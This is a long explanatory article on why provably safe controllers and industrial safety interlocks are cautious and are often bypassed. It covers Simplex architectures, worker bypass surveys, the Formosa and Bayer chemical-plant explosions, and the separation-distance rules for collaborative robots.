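# Why provably safe controllers are often abandoned in deployment, and what that implies for AI

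## What a provably safe controller is and why it tends to be cautious

A controller is a device or program that uses sensor readings to determine what a machine does next, such as the thermostat in an incubator, the autopilot in an aircraft, or the software that works the brakes of a self-driving car. A provably safe controller comes with a mathematical proof that the machine will stay out of dangerous states as long as stated assumptions hold. Engineers have worked on such controllers for decades, but a proof does not ensure that a controller stays in use after it is installed. Operators have disabled some safeguards of this kind, engineers have loosened or removed others, and some have stayed in service for years. The reasons matter for AI because several lines of AI safety research now aim at similar guarantees.

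Users tend to notice first that these controllers are conservative, meaning they intervene, stop or refuse in many situations that would have turned out fine anyway. Most of this caution comes from how the proofs work.

### The safe set

The state of a car driving straight at a wall is the set of numbers that predict its motion, here its distance from the wall, d, and its speed, v. The rule "Do not touch the wall" is not enough to keep the car safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken the rule but cannot stop in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the states in which the car has not crashed from the safe set, the smaller group of states from which it can still stop. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate b, the safe set contains every state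 with d ≥ v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop.

A safety proof must establish forward invariance, which means that a machine starting inside the safe set stays inside it for all future time. This depends on both the machine and its controller. For example, a car stays in the safe set if its controller brakes at the edge, but leaves if it keeps accelerating.

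Real controllers also act at intervals, which requires extra distance. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) works this out for an automated car that must stop for a stationary obstacle. The safety controller decides once per period T. Before approving a command, it has to allow for the car accelerating at its maximum rate a for the whole period and braking only afterwards, so the gap must be at least vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b). With the same car, a period of half a second and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that comes to about 54 metres instead of 40. The car needs the full extra 14 metres only if it accelerates at its maximum rate for the whole half second, which most of the time it doesn't.

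### Fallback controllers

A proof for a complicated controller, such as a neural network, is usually out of reach. The common way round this is to leave the complicated controller unproved and put a simple, trusted one beside it. Engineers call the arrangement the Simplex architecture. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe its parts as an advanced controller, a baseline controller (the fallback) and a switching logic that chooses between them. In its basic form, each control cycle runs as follows:

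1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The switching logic uses a model of the machine to compute the state that the command would lead to.
3. If that state lies inside the fallback's safe set, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it lies outside, the switching logic discards the command and the fallback takes over. In the car, it brakes.

The proof is a short induction. The fallback keeps the machine in the safe set from any state in the set, and the switching logic blocks every command that would take the machine out, so it never leaves. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so the controller's owner can replace it without repeating the proof.

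*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. A fast but unverifiable sorting program runs beside a slow, verified one. A checker tests whether the fast program's output is in order, and if the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the data instead. The result is always correct and usually quick. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal flight controller is meant to stay within the stability limits of a simpler secondary controller derived from the Boeing 747.

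All of this assumes that the fallback works. According to Maderbacher and colleagues, the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback and correct switching logic without addressing the hard part, which is how to obtain them.

### Where the caution comes from

Some of the caution comes from worst-case assumptions, as with the 14 metres above. Some comes from the need to leave room for recovery, because a robot can keep drifting after the fallback takes over. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system for a delivery robot that may stray at most 1 metre from its path. The paper reports 1,000 simulated runs with an injected steering fault. With one of the fallbacks, the system switched at 0.41 metres on average, less than half the limit, and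 in the worst run the robot still drifted to 0.98 metres before it recovered.

Over-approximation in the proof also makes the controller cautious. Nobody can compute the exact set of recoverable states for most machines, so the proof uses simpler shapes that err on the safe side. Typically, an ellipse is drawn inside an irregular region, and every state outside the ellipse is forbidden, including those from which recovery is easy. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the ellipses of the classic Simplex design as usually very conservative and an unnecessary restriction on the better controller. In a simulated racing car, Maderbacher and colleagues varied how large a block of starting positions each proof had to cover. Over 15,000 control cycles, the fallback took over 123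 times with the smallest blocks and 268 times with the largest. The proof method caused the extra interventions, not danger on the track.

Sensor uncertainty makes the controller more cautious. The controller acts on an estimate of the state, but safety has to hold for the true state. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) starts from this problem. If the position estimate may be off by a metre, the controller has to keep an extra metre from obstacles. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) considers vehicles whose location error grows between satellite fixes, and warns that such errors can make a safety guarantee meaningless unless the design allows for them. When robots plan from a compressed, learned representation of camera images, the compression can merge a harmless state with a dangerous one,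 and a filter that receives only the merged version has to treat both as dangerous. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) aims to measure how much caution this adds.

### The proof covers the model

A safety proof applies to a model, a set of equations that only approximates the real machine. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from the model are invalid where the real system deviates significantly from it.

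The delivery robot shows how large the gap between model and world can be. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept all 4,000 runs within the 1-metre limit. On the physical robot, Jäger and colleagues found that the same look-ahead allowed maximum deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres, depending on the fallback and the curve. Only a look-ahead of 15 steps, a number that came from testing rather than the theorem, held the limit in every configuration. The longer look-ahead makes the controller switch to its fallback earlier, so the mismatch made it even more cautious.

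A controller can tolerate some mismatches between its model and the real system. In *Safe Temperature Regulation*, Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues proved a heating controller safe with a theorem prover and ran it on a real incubator, where the air had to stay within a band of 1.25 °C. The temperature stayed in the band with two different calibrations, and also when they nearly doubled the heat capacity in the model. It left the band when they set the heat-loss coefficient 50% too high. Trying to construct the proof had also exposed assumptions that the designers had made without noticing, including a minimum power for the heater. This is an advantage over testing alone, because the operator learns which conditions to watch.

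Timing is another weak point. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that guarantees for continuous time do not automatically extend to controllers that sample or respond late. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses the term "operational design domain" for the full set of assumptions behind a safety monitor, including the machine's dynamics, the size of disturbances and the perception system. Outside that domain, the monitor's output may be wrong.

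Even the fallback can fail to satisfy the safety constraint. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports tests of a safety filter for adaptive cruise control in which the filter fell back to emergency braking at 1,224 steps. At 812 of them, braking still did not satisfy the constraint. The constraint includes a margin, so these violations were not necessarily crashes. But the guarantee depends on the fallback satisfying the constraint, and the tests did not establish that, so the paper treats its safety result as empirical.

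An error in the model can also allow an unsafe controller to be proved safe. Selvaraj and colleagues built a model on the plausible assumption that obstacles appear only where the car still has room to stop. Because the model applied this assumption afresh in every cycle, an obstacle in effect moved away whenever the car came too close, and a controller that kept accelerating passed the proof. In a second model, the assumptions about the rest of the car were so strong that safety held whatever the controller did. Selvaraj and colleagues propose extra conditions that fail when either mistake is present.

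### Hidden assumptions in published guarantees

Much current work on safe robots uses control barrier functions. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller may choose only commands that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a tuning constant. The closer the machine gets to the edge, the more slowly it must approach, and once at the edge it may not move outward.

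The theorem behind this is correct, but Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that authors often invoke it without checking its main condition, which is that the machine can always satisfy the inequality with its limited brakes and motors. Without that check, the guarantee is only the tautology that the system is safe if some controller exists that keeps it safe. Kim calls an unchecked function a "candidate" and uses "control barrier function" only for a verified one.

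In a flawed argument of this type, the theory is stated for machines in general but tested on a robot modelled as if it could stop instantly. Such a robot is trivially safe among fixed obstacles because it can always stand still. In Kim's simulations these robots never collided, with or without a barrier function. Robots with inertia collided in 87% to 93% of trials under a naive rule that looked only a step or two ahead. With a barrier function, they never collided at the two lowest settings of its tuning constant, at any speed tested, but collided in up to 82% of trials at the highest. The low settings also make a robot slow down far from obstacles and avoid places it could safely enter. Kim adds that a run of trials without collisions does not prove that the next one will be safe. The review documents a recurring error but does not count how many published controllers have it.

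### Proved, certified and merely cautious

People call controllers "safe" on very different grounds. A proved controller has a mathematical proof of the kind described above, with its assumptions written down.

A certified controller meets a safety target under a recognised standard, and the evidence may be analysis, testing or statistics. Hobbs and colleagues define certification as a finding that a system conforms to the criteria for its class, which is different from proving a theorem about it. The 777's secondary controller is an example of a certified controller. Sha trusts it because it is based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years.

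A merely cautious controller has neither. Its designers have tuned or trained it to hold back. In Kim's example, a robot trained with a penalty for violating a barrier condition moved among 20 moving obstacles. The penalty cut the collision rate from 19.4% to 15.6%, which is useful, but there is no proven bound on that rate.

This distinction matters when counting abandoned safeguards. The formula for following distance in self-driving cars is a proved rule, and the braking margins in American train control are certified, but many of the better-known removals involved behaviour that was only cautious. Evidence about one kind applies to another only if the safeguard was removed for a reason both kinds share, such as too many needless stops.

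### Four outcomes

Once a safeguard is in use, or on offer, one of four things happens to it.

- Bypassed: someone disables it or works around it while it stays nominally installed. A driver covers the distance sensor.
- Loosened: someone changes its settings or assumptions so that it intervenes less. An engineer tells the controller to count on stronger brakes.
- Replaced: the owner removes it, or never adopts it, in favour of something with weaker guarantees.
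- Kept: it stays in use with its protection intact.

A safe controller can intervene less often and still keep its guarantee. Maderbacher and colleagues let their racing car extend its safe set during the drive, with a separate proof for each extension, which gave the advanced controller more room and kept the guarantee. Raising Kim's constant to make the robot move faster, without checking the brakes again, loosens the guarantee.

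### Why most interventions are false

A false intervention is a stop, warning or refusal when there was no danger. If danger is rare, most interventions will be false even when the safeguard is accurate. Suppose that 1 decision in 10,000 would lead to harm, and that the safeguard catches 99% of those but also triggers by mistake on 1% of the harmless ones. In a million decisions, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and interrupt 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 99% of its 10,098 interventions would be false.

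Better detection hardly changes this. Perfect detection would raise the number of true interventions from 99 to 100. On average, about one in every hundred interventions a user sees would still be genuine. To make even half of them genuine, the false-trigger rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, but the margins described above raise it.

How much that matters depends on the consequences of each false intervention. Hobbs and colleagues compare aircraft collision avoidance, where a needless manoeuvre interrupts the mission, with lift doors, where designers can accept false alarms more readily because people can nearly always take the stairs.

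## Safety interlocks on factory machines and in chemical plants

An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. On a lathe or a press, it is usually a switch on the guard door. Opening the door cuts the drive, and the machine cannot start again until the door is shut. In a chemical plant, the condition more often depends on temperature, pressure or flow. The control system reads a sensor and holds a valve closed while the reading is outside the permitted range.

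A door interlock is much cruder than the controllers in the previous section. It has no model of the machine's motion and no estimate of where the worker's hands are. It rules out every state in which the door is open and the machine is running, although many of those states are harmless, and its fallback is to stop the machine.

Interlocks are certified rather than proved safe. The international standard ISO 14119 covers the design and choice of the door switch. *Safety of machinery*, a page on that standard from the British standards body BSI, refers readers to ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 for the circuit that processes the signal and stops the machine. Those two standards grade a circuit mainly by how likely it is to fail dangerously in an hour of operation. For chemical plants, the American standard ANSI/ISA 84.00.01 recommends a safety system separate from the ordinary process controls.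 A certified failure rate applies only while the interlock is in use, and workers often bypass it. One way is to push a spare actuator, the part that normally sits on the door, into the switch so that the circuit registers a closed door.

### How often workers bypass them

The most detailed figures come from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body of the country's workplace accident insurers. Its *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, reports a survey that ran from 2020 to 2022 ("defeating" means bypassing). On average, the 839 respondents estimated that workers bypass safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they work for or supervise. They estimated that the bypass is permanent on 10% of machines and lasts only for a particular task on the other 17.2%.

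These figures are respondents' estimates, not counts of machines. DGUV advertised a five-minute questionnaire at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and on social media, and anyone interested could fill it in. Just under 70% of respondents were safety professionals, and people who worry about bypassing were presumably more likely to answer. Their estimates varied widely, and a simple average gives an estimate for a small workshop as much weight as one for a large factory. At least one breakdown cannot be right as printed, because it places everyone who considered bypassing at least sometimes tolerable, 18.6% of the total, in firms with fewer than 50 employees, but only 14% of respondents came from such firms.

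The differences between kinds of safeguard are large enough to be informative still. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that workers frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, such as interlocked doors, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards, such as fences, and 14.9% for light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV's explanation for the low figure is that people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. The answers about tasks fit this explanation. Respondents most often said that workers bypass safeguards for troubleshooting (63.3%), setup and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In all of these jobs, the worker may need to watch the machine move from close up, which a closed guard can prevent.

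Managers often know that safeguards are being bypassed. In 50.7% of answers, a superior had been aware of a bypass in the company, and only 16.9% of respondents could rule this out. More than a fifth had seen the manufacturer's own staff bypass safeguards during installation or servicing, and a few reported machines that arrived with substitute actuators. The estimated share of machines with bypassed safeguards was 33% in companies where managers tolerated the practice and 22.9% where they did not. Respondents from the tolerant companies were about twice as likely to report that a bypass had caused an accident (36.8% against 17.9%).

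DGUV reads this as evidence of management's influence. That may well be right, but the survey cannot establish it, because DGUV treats a superior's knowledge of a bypass as tolerance, and superiors can learn of a bypass through an accident. The accident figures also count respondents who knew of any such accident, however long ago, so they do not mean that a worker in a tolerant company faces twice the risk. DGUV's *Checklist* (2019) attributes a quarter of accidents on stationary machines to bypassed devices. This widely used figure has a similar weakness, since it is also an estimate by safety experts.

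The usual point of comparison is an earlier German study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), which combined a general questionnaire with a close examination of about 200 machines. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), a summary of the results by three members of the team, put the share of bypassed devices at 37%.

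| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Industry | Metalworking | All sectors |
| Respondents | 940, mainly through the insurers' training centres | 839, through fairs, journals and social media |
| Permanent bypass | 14% | 10% |
| Temporary bypass | 23% | 17.2% |

The two surveys can't reliably show whether bypassing became rarer. Their totals suggest a fall of about a quarter, but the later survey's figure for wood and metal companies alone, 39.6%, suggests a slight rise. The share of bypassed devices is also a different measure from the share of affected machines. If every machine had four guards and workers bypassed one on each, the first would be 25% and the second 100%. The later group also includes woodworking, and the two surveys recruited people differently. In the later survey, 57.3% of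 respondents thought bypassing had become rarer over ten years and 18.5% thought it had become more common, but many of them are responsible for preventing it, so their optimism is weak evidence.

The studies support the view that bypassing is common and isn't limited to old equipment. A survey by the Swiss accident insurer Suva, cited in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), found bypassed devices in half of 300 companies. According to the same paper, half of the bypassed machines in the German study of 2006 carried a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements.

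### Designing machines so that workers have less reason to bypass

In the second part of the 2006 study, inspectors who found a bypassed device filled in a detailed form and asked the operator about it, collecting 202 cases. Lüken and colleagues report that some machines had special operating modes that were unusable without a bypass. Operators also rated the added danger much lower than the inspectors did, and in many cases bypassing made the work faster and had no bad consequences for them.

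Workers also bypass guards on machines that have a safe way to do every job. *Machine safety* (2012), an article in the German safety-standards newsletter KANBrief, attributes this to poor ergonomics, above all a blocked view and a slower pace of work. It places much of the responsibility on manufacturers. The EU Machinery Directive required them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and they can foresee that workers will bypass a guard that gets in the way of the work.

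The German insurers' research institute developed a method for judging this in advance. As DGUV's *MaSeM*, the page for its web version, explains, the incentive to bypass depends on what the worker would gain from it. The designer goes through the machine's tasks in each operating mode, such as automatic running, setup, test runs and servicing:

1. The designer checks whether the machine permits the task in that mode, and whether a worker can do it without bypassing the device. If the answer is no, DGUV considers the machine unsafe, however small the other benefits of a bypass.
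2. The designer rates each benefit of working without the device. A chart from the safety-equipment maker Pilz, *Stop manipulation*, gives the scale as none, minor or substantial.
3. If there is an incentive, the designer changes the machine or adds an operating mode to remove or reduce it.
4. If some incentive remains, the designer adds measures that make a bypass harder.

A fitter may need to watch a cutting tool approach the workpiece. If the machine has only an automatic mode, the door must be shut, so the fitter cannot see the tool or do the task. A setup mode might let the tool creep forward with the door open for as long as the fitter holds down a button. The fitter then has no reason to tamper with the door switch, and full protection remains in place in automatic mode.

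KANBrief ranks removing the incentive to bypass an interlock ahead of obstructing the bypass (with coded actuators, for instance) and detecting it (with control software that flags implausible signals). The order matters because a coded switch stops the fitter from using a spare actuator, but the fitter still can't see the tool and so still has a reason to bypass the interlock.

ISO included the method in an annex to the 2013 edition of ISO 14119. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), still gives guidance on minimising foreseeable bypassing. It is harder to say whether the method reduces bypassing in practice. In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, five safety practitioners applied a related tool, adapted for machines already in use, to 18 machines and 37 activities in four Quebec plants. They gave it a satisfaction score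 of 82%. But they chose machines whose safeguards workers were already bypassing, so the exercise could not show whether the tool distinguishes such machines from those whose safeguards workers leave alone. It also did not measure bypassing afterwards.

When asked what would help most, 72.4% of respondents to the later German survey chose "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part. Robots that slow down near people use a related idea. The next most common choice was clear commitment from management, at 66.9%.

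### Formosa Plastics, Illiopolis, 2004

The surveys show roughly how often workers bypass interlocks, but not how a bypass leads to an accident. The best sources on that are two investigations by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines. Both concern disasters, so they cannot show how often a bypass causes no harm.

*Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007) describes the Formosa plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, which made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas, in pressurised reactors. Operators emptied each reactor through a valve at the bottom. An interlock kept that valve closed whenever the reactor's pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch (psi), which prevented anyone from draining a reactor in the middle of a batch.

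An emergency procedure, however, required operators to open the bottom valve if the pressure in a reactor rose too far and cooling, venting and chemical inhibitors all failed. They were supposed to connect the reactor to an empty one, so that the extra volume would keep the pressure below the level at which the relief device released vinyl chloride into the air, which the company had to report to regulators. But the pressure in such an emergency was well above 10 psi, so the interlock held the valve shut. Borden Chemical, the previous owner, therefore gave the air hoses on the valves quick-connect fittings, which let an operator unplug a valve from its controller and force it open with an emergency air hose. A supervisor had to authorise this but did not have to be there. Anyone could reach the hose, and nothing alerted the rest of the plant when someone used it.

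On the night of 23 April 2004 an operator was cleaning reactor D306. He died in the explosion that followed, so the Board reconstructed his actions from the positions of valves and hoses. He next had to drain the wash water on the lower floor, where he probably went by mistake to reactor D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four and was running at about 70 psi. The bottom valve would not open. The controls there did not display the reactor's operating status, and operators did not normally carry radios, so he would have had to climb the stairs to check. He apparently concluded that the valve was faulty and connected the emergency hose. The vinyl chloride ignited within about five minutes. The explosion killed five workers, seriously injured three and destroyed much of the plant.

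The interlock had intervened in the situation it was designed for, but the operator thought it had malfunctioned. From where he stood, he could not tell a working interlock on a full reactor from a stuck valve on an empty one.

The companies had several chances to fix the bypass. In 1992 a hazard analysis team recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass in person and that a key-operated override replace the hose. Borden did neither. In 1999 another team considered an accidental transfer from a running reactor, which had already happened once. The team recognised that it could cause fire and injury, but accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient. When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it cut the group leaders, who knew when a bypass was appropriate, and left a single shift supervisor in charge of the whole site.

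Then, in February 2004, an operator used the hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into another tank, which released vinyl chloride outdoors. Formosa retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a new bypass design. The staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and D310 exploded three weeks after the deadline.

### Bayer CropScience, Institute, 2008

At the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, operators routinely bypassed an interlock because the equipment could not meet the interlock's condition. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) attributes this practice to a weak heater.

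The plant made the pesticide methomyl. Some of it remained in waste solvent, and operators destroyed this residue in a heated 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater. At about 135 °C, methomyl breaks down as fast as it enters. In a colder vessel it accumulates, and because its breakdown releases heat, the reaction can run out of control if a large amount builds up. Operators therefore had to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, then circulate and heat it before adding any waste. Interlocks kept the feed valve closed until the temperature reached the required minimum, the pressure was below the maximum and the solvent was circulating.

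The original design specified a minimum of 85 °C. When that proved too low, engineers raised it to 135 °C and added a heater, but operators told the Board that the heater could only reach about 130 °C. To start the unit, some of them would bypass the temperature interlock once the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target, open the valve by hand and let the reaction heat the solvent the rest of the way. This worked when the vessel already held hot solvent and the waste was of normal strength. To those operators, keeping the valve closed for the last few degrees was a false intervention that they could expect at startup.

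Bypassing an interlock was supposed to require a password that operators did not have, but supervisors commonly left themselves logged in. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's press release *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), the investigations manager said that managers had known of earlier bypasses. The team that analysed the unit's hazards in 2005 apparently did not know about them. It assumed that the interlocks were active in every operating mode and concluded, partly for that reason, that the residue treater needed no further protection.

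In August 2008 Bayer restarted the unit with a new control system and a new residue treater. Upstream, a missing valve and a broken one had upset the solvent mixture, so the waste contained as much as 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22% or so. The staff never filled the treater with clean solvent or heated it. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some were used to doing, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m. on 28 August an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty treater.

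When another operator started the circulation pump that evening, the contents were at 60 to 65 °C. The temperature then climbed because the chemicals were decomposing. The heater's steam valve was closed, but the rise looked much like that of a normal startup, and the control-room operator believed the heater was working. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m., killing two employees whom the control room had sent to investigate the rising pressure. The authorities advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

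Lowering the setpoint might have prevented this. A minimum of 125 °C would have let operators start the unit with the heater they had, and it would still have kept the valve closed on an unheated vessel. Engineers would have had to check the chemistry before lowering the setpoint, or else repair the heater. A bypass required neither, but it removed the whole temperature check when operators only needed the minimum to be a few degrees lower.

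### False trips and the rules for a bypass

Process engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip, and a false one a spurious or nuisance trip. Two other safeguards in Bayer's unit had a record of troublesome trips and alarms. During the restart, a faulty relay shut down the centrifuges whenever operators ran both at once. Over the same days, a genuine high-level trip kept aborting the centrifuge cycles. The level was high because methomyl had not crystallised out of the solvent, the same fault that was overloading the waste. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the operators thought the two problems were linked and bypassed the high-level trip. The false trips had kept them from recognising a genuine one that could have warned them about the waste.

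The second safeguard was a monitor for leaks of methyl isocyanate, the gas released at Bhopal in 1984. The monitor began giving false alarms in May 2008, and Bayer restarted the unit before repairing the monitor. On the night of the explosion, the emergency staff did not know it was out of service and assumed it would sound if there was a leak.

Plants cannot ban bypasses, because maintenance and testing sometimes require them. Guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, calls for controlling them with a written policy, a check that the bypass method is appropriate, monitoring of the process during the bypass, a time limit, and a record that reaches everyone affected. ANSI/ISA 84.00.01 also requires keys or passwords to protect bypass switches. Bayer had passwords, but they were useless because logins were left open.

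Another approach is to stop counting safeguards that people can easily bypass. In layer of protection analysis, engineers list the safeguards against an accident and give credit only to those that are independent and whose effectiveness they can measure and audit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that Formosa's interlock would probably fail this test because its bypass was easy, poorly controlled and untraceable. The supervisor's permission would not count either, because engineers using this method give no credit for procedures. The analysis would therefore have shown, before anyone made a mistake, that the plant had no recognised protection against someone opening the valve on a running reactor. The Board later recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses similarly examine the risk of deliberate bypassing instead of assuming that safeguards are active.

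After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's three other American PVC plants introduced written permits for bypasses. A manager has to sign each permit, the permit has to name alternative safeguards, and someone has to review the bypass every 24 hours. The Board thought such a policy, together with physical control of the air hoses, would probably have prevented the accident.

Physical controls can fail too. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, every reactor's bottom valve had a chain with two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator the other. Because someone always had to stay in the control room, the rules required the control-room operator to hand over the second key there. In May 2005 a cleaning operator collected that key, went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and transferred the contents of a running batch, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

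## Collaborative robots that slow down or stop near people

Most factories separate people from industrial robots with a fence and an interlocked gate. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an arm meant to share a space with people without the fence. *Cobots*, a technology briefing from the Austrian Parliament, describes these robots as usually somewhat less powerful than ordinary industrial robots, but cheaper, more flexible and easier to program.

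Two methods provide most of the protection for people near collaborative robots. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops early enough to be still before anyone can reach it. In power and force limiting, the moving robot may touch a person, but only with forces and pressures below set limits. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) lists two further modes. In a monitored stop, the robot stays powered but pauses its work while a person is in the shared space. In hand-guided operation, it moves only when the operator guides it.

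### Where the rules are

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. In 2016 ISO supplemented the standard's 2011 edition with ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification on collaborative robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification as the first comprehensive framework for people and robots working together, with limits on force, pressure and speed.

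ISO has since moved most of those requirements into the second part of the revised standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The rules for separation distance are now in a normative annex, which makes them part of the requirements, while the limits for contact are in an informative annex. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can verify only a whole application as collaborative, not an arm alone. For example, an arm carrying a hot metal bolt poses a different hazard from the same arm carrying a box of tissues.

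### The separation distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any moving hazardous part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from the specification:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can walk towards the robot before it has stopped. It equals v_h(T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed, T_r the robot's reaction time and T_s its stopping time. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), engineers use 1.6 metres per second for v_h if nothing measures the person's actual speed.
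- S_r is how far the robot moves before it reacts, v_r × T_r, where v_r is its speed.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensors' field before they detect it.
- Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second, and that the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. In 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.1 m before it reacts and, if it brakes evenly, another 0.15 m while stopping. With 0.3 m for the last three terms together, the distance comes to 1.19 m, or about 1.2 m. (These values are only for illustration.)

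More than half of that distance allows for a person walking straight at the robot the whole time it is stopping, which people seldom do. This is a worst-case margin, like the car's extra 14 metres. The protection also depends on accurate inputs, so if someone runs or the robot's brakes have worn, a collision can happen at a distance the formula permits.

The distance grows quickly with speed, because a faster robot needs longer to stop and the person keeps walking in the meantime. With the same brakes and allowances, the example gives:

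| Robot speed | Stopping time | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.79 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.19 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 2.22 m |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 metres per second makes a circular zone about three and a half times as large in area.

A controller can also solve the formula for speed. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) derives the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person at distance S, where a is the robot's deceleration and C now includes all the sensor allowances:

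v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

In the example, a person standing 0.8 m away limits the robot to about half a metre per second, so a movement takes twice as long as at full speed. If the person is closer than 0.46 m, the robot may not move towards them at all.

Many installations use only a few fixed distances. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the typical arrangement as three zones, in which the robot runs at full speed, slows down or stops. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that industry usually uses an even simpler arrangement, in which a light curtain surrounds the robot's workspace and the robot stops as soon as someone crosses it.

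The same paper cites formal methods that let a robot keep working with a person only about 0.2 m away. These methods calculate an outer bound on the space that the robot and the person could each reach, so the robot doesn't have to stop for a person who can't get in its way. Here the controller with the stronger mathematical basis is the less cautious of the two, but unlike a light curtain, it needs continuous measurements of the person's position and posture.

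### What the zone costs in output

A fast robot in a large zone can produce less than a slow robot in a small one. Suppose the extra metre in the table includes a walkway where someone passes twice a minute, and the robot loses 15 seconds stopping and restarting each time. It then loses half its working time, which cancels the gain from doubling its speed, and with any more traffic it produces less than the slower robot.

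In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in two working factory cells. Engineers commonly size the zone for the worst case, without knowing where people will walk. The team recorded people's movements on camera over several production shifts and used software to separate those working at the cell from those just passing. For each permissible zone size, they calculated the highest robot speed it allowed and replayed the recorded movements to count the stops it would have caused. They recommended the size that lost the least time to stops and slow running combined.

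In one cell, this reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues call their figures indicative rather than representative, and they could not publish the underlying data because of non-disclosure agreements. They also cite a laboratory study by Scalera and colleagues (2022), in which zones that changed size as the robot moved cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone. That study assumed perfect knowledge of the person's position, so it probably overstates what a factory could gain.

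Such a smaller zone does not count as loosening, because the robot still has room to stop. Even so, the team could not recruit a third company. Firms worried about data protection, and the two that took part were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, since any change meant a new risk assessment. Both had allowed the camera only because it did not affect the robot. Certification can therefore keep needless caution in place, but it presumably also deters engineers from shrinking a zone without checking the stopping distance.

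Bajrami and colleagues also report a 2025 survey of German system integrators, the firms that build robot cells. Of the respondents, 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Only 32% thought it was worth using data to reassess a cell already in operation.

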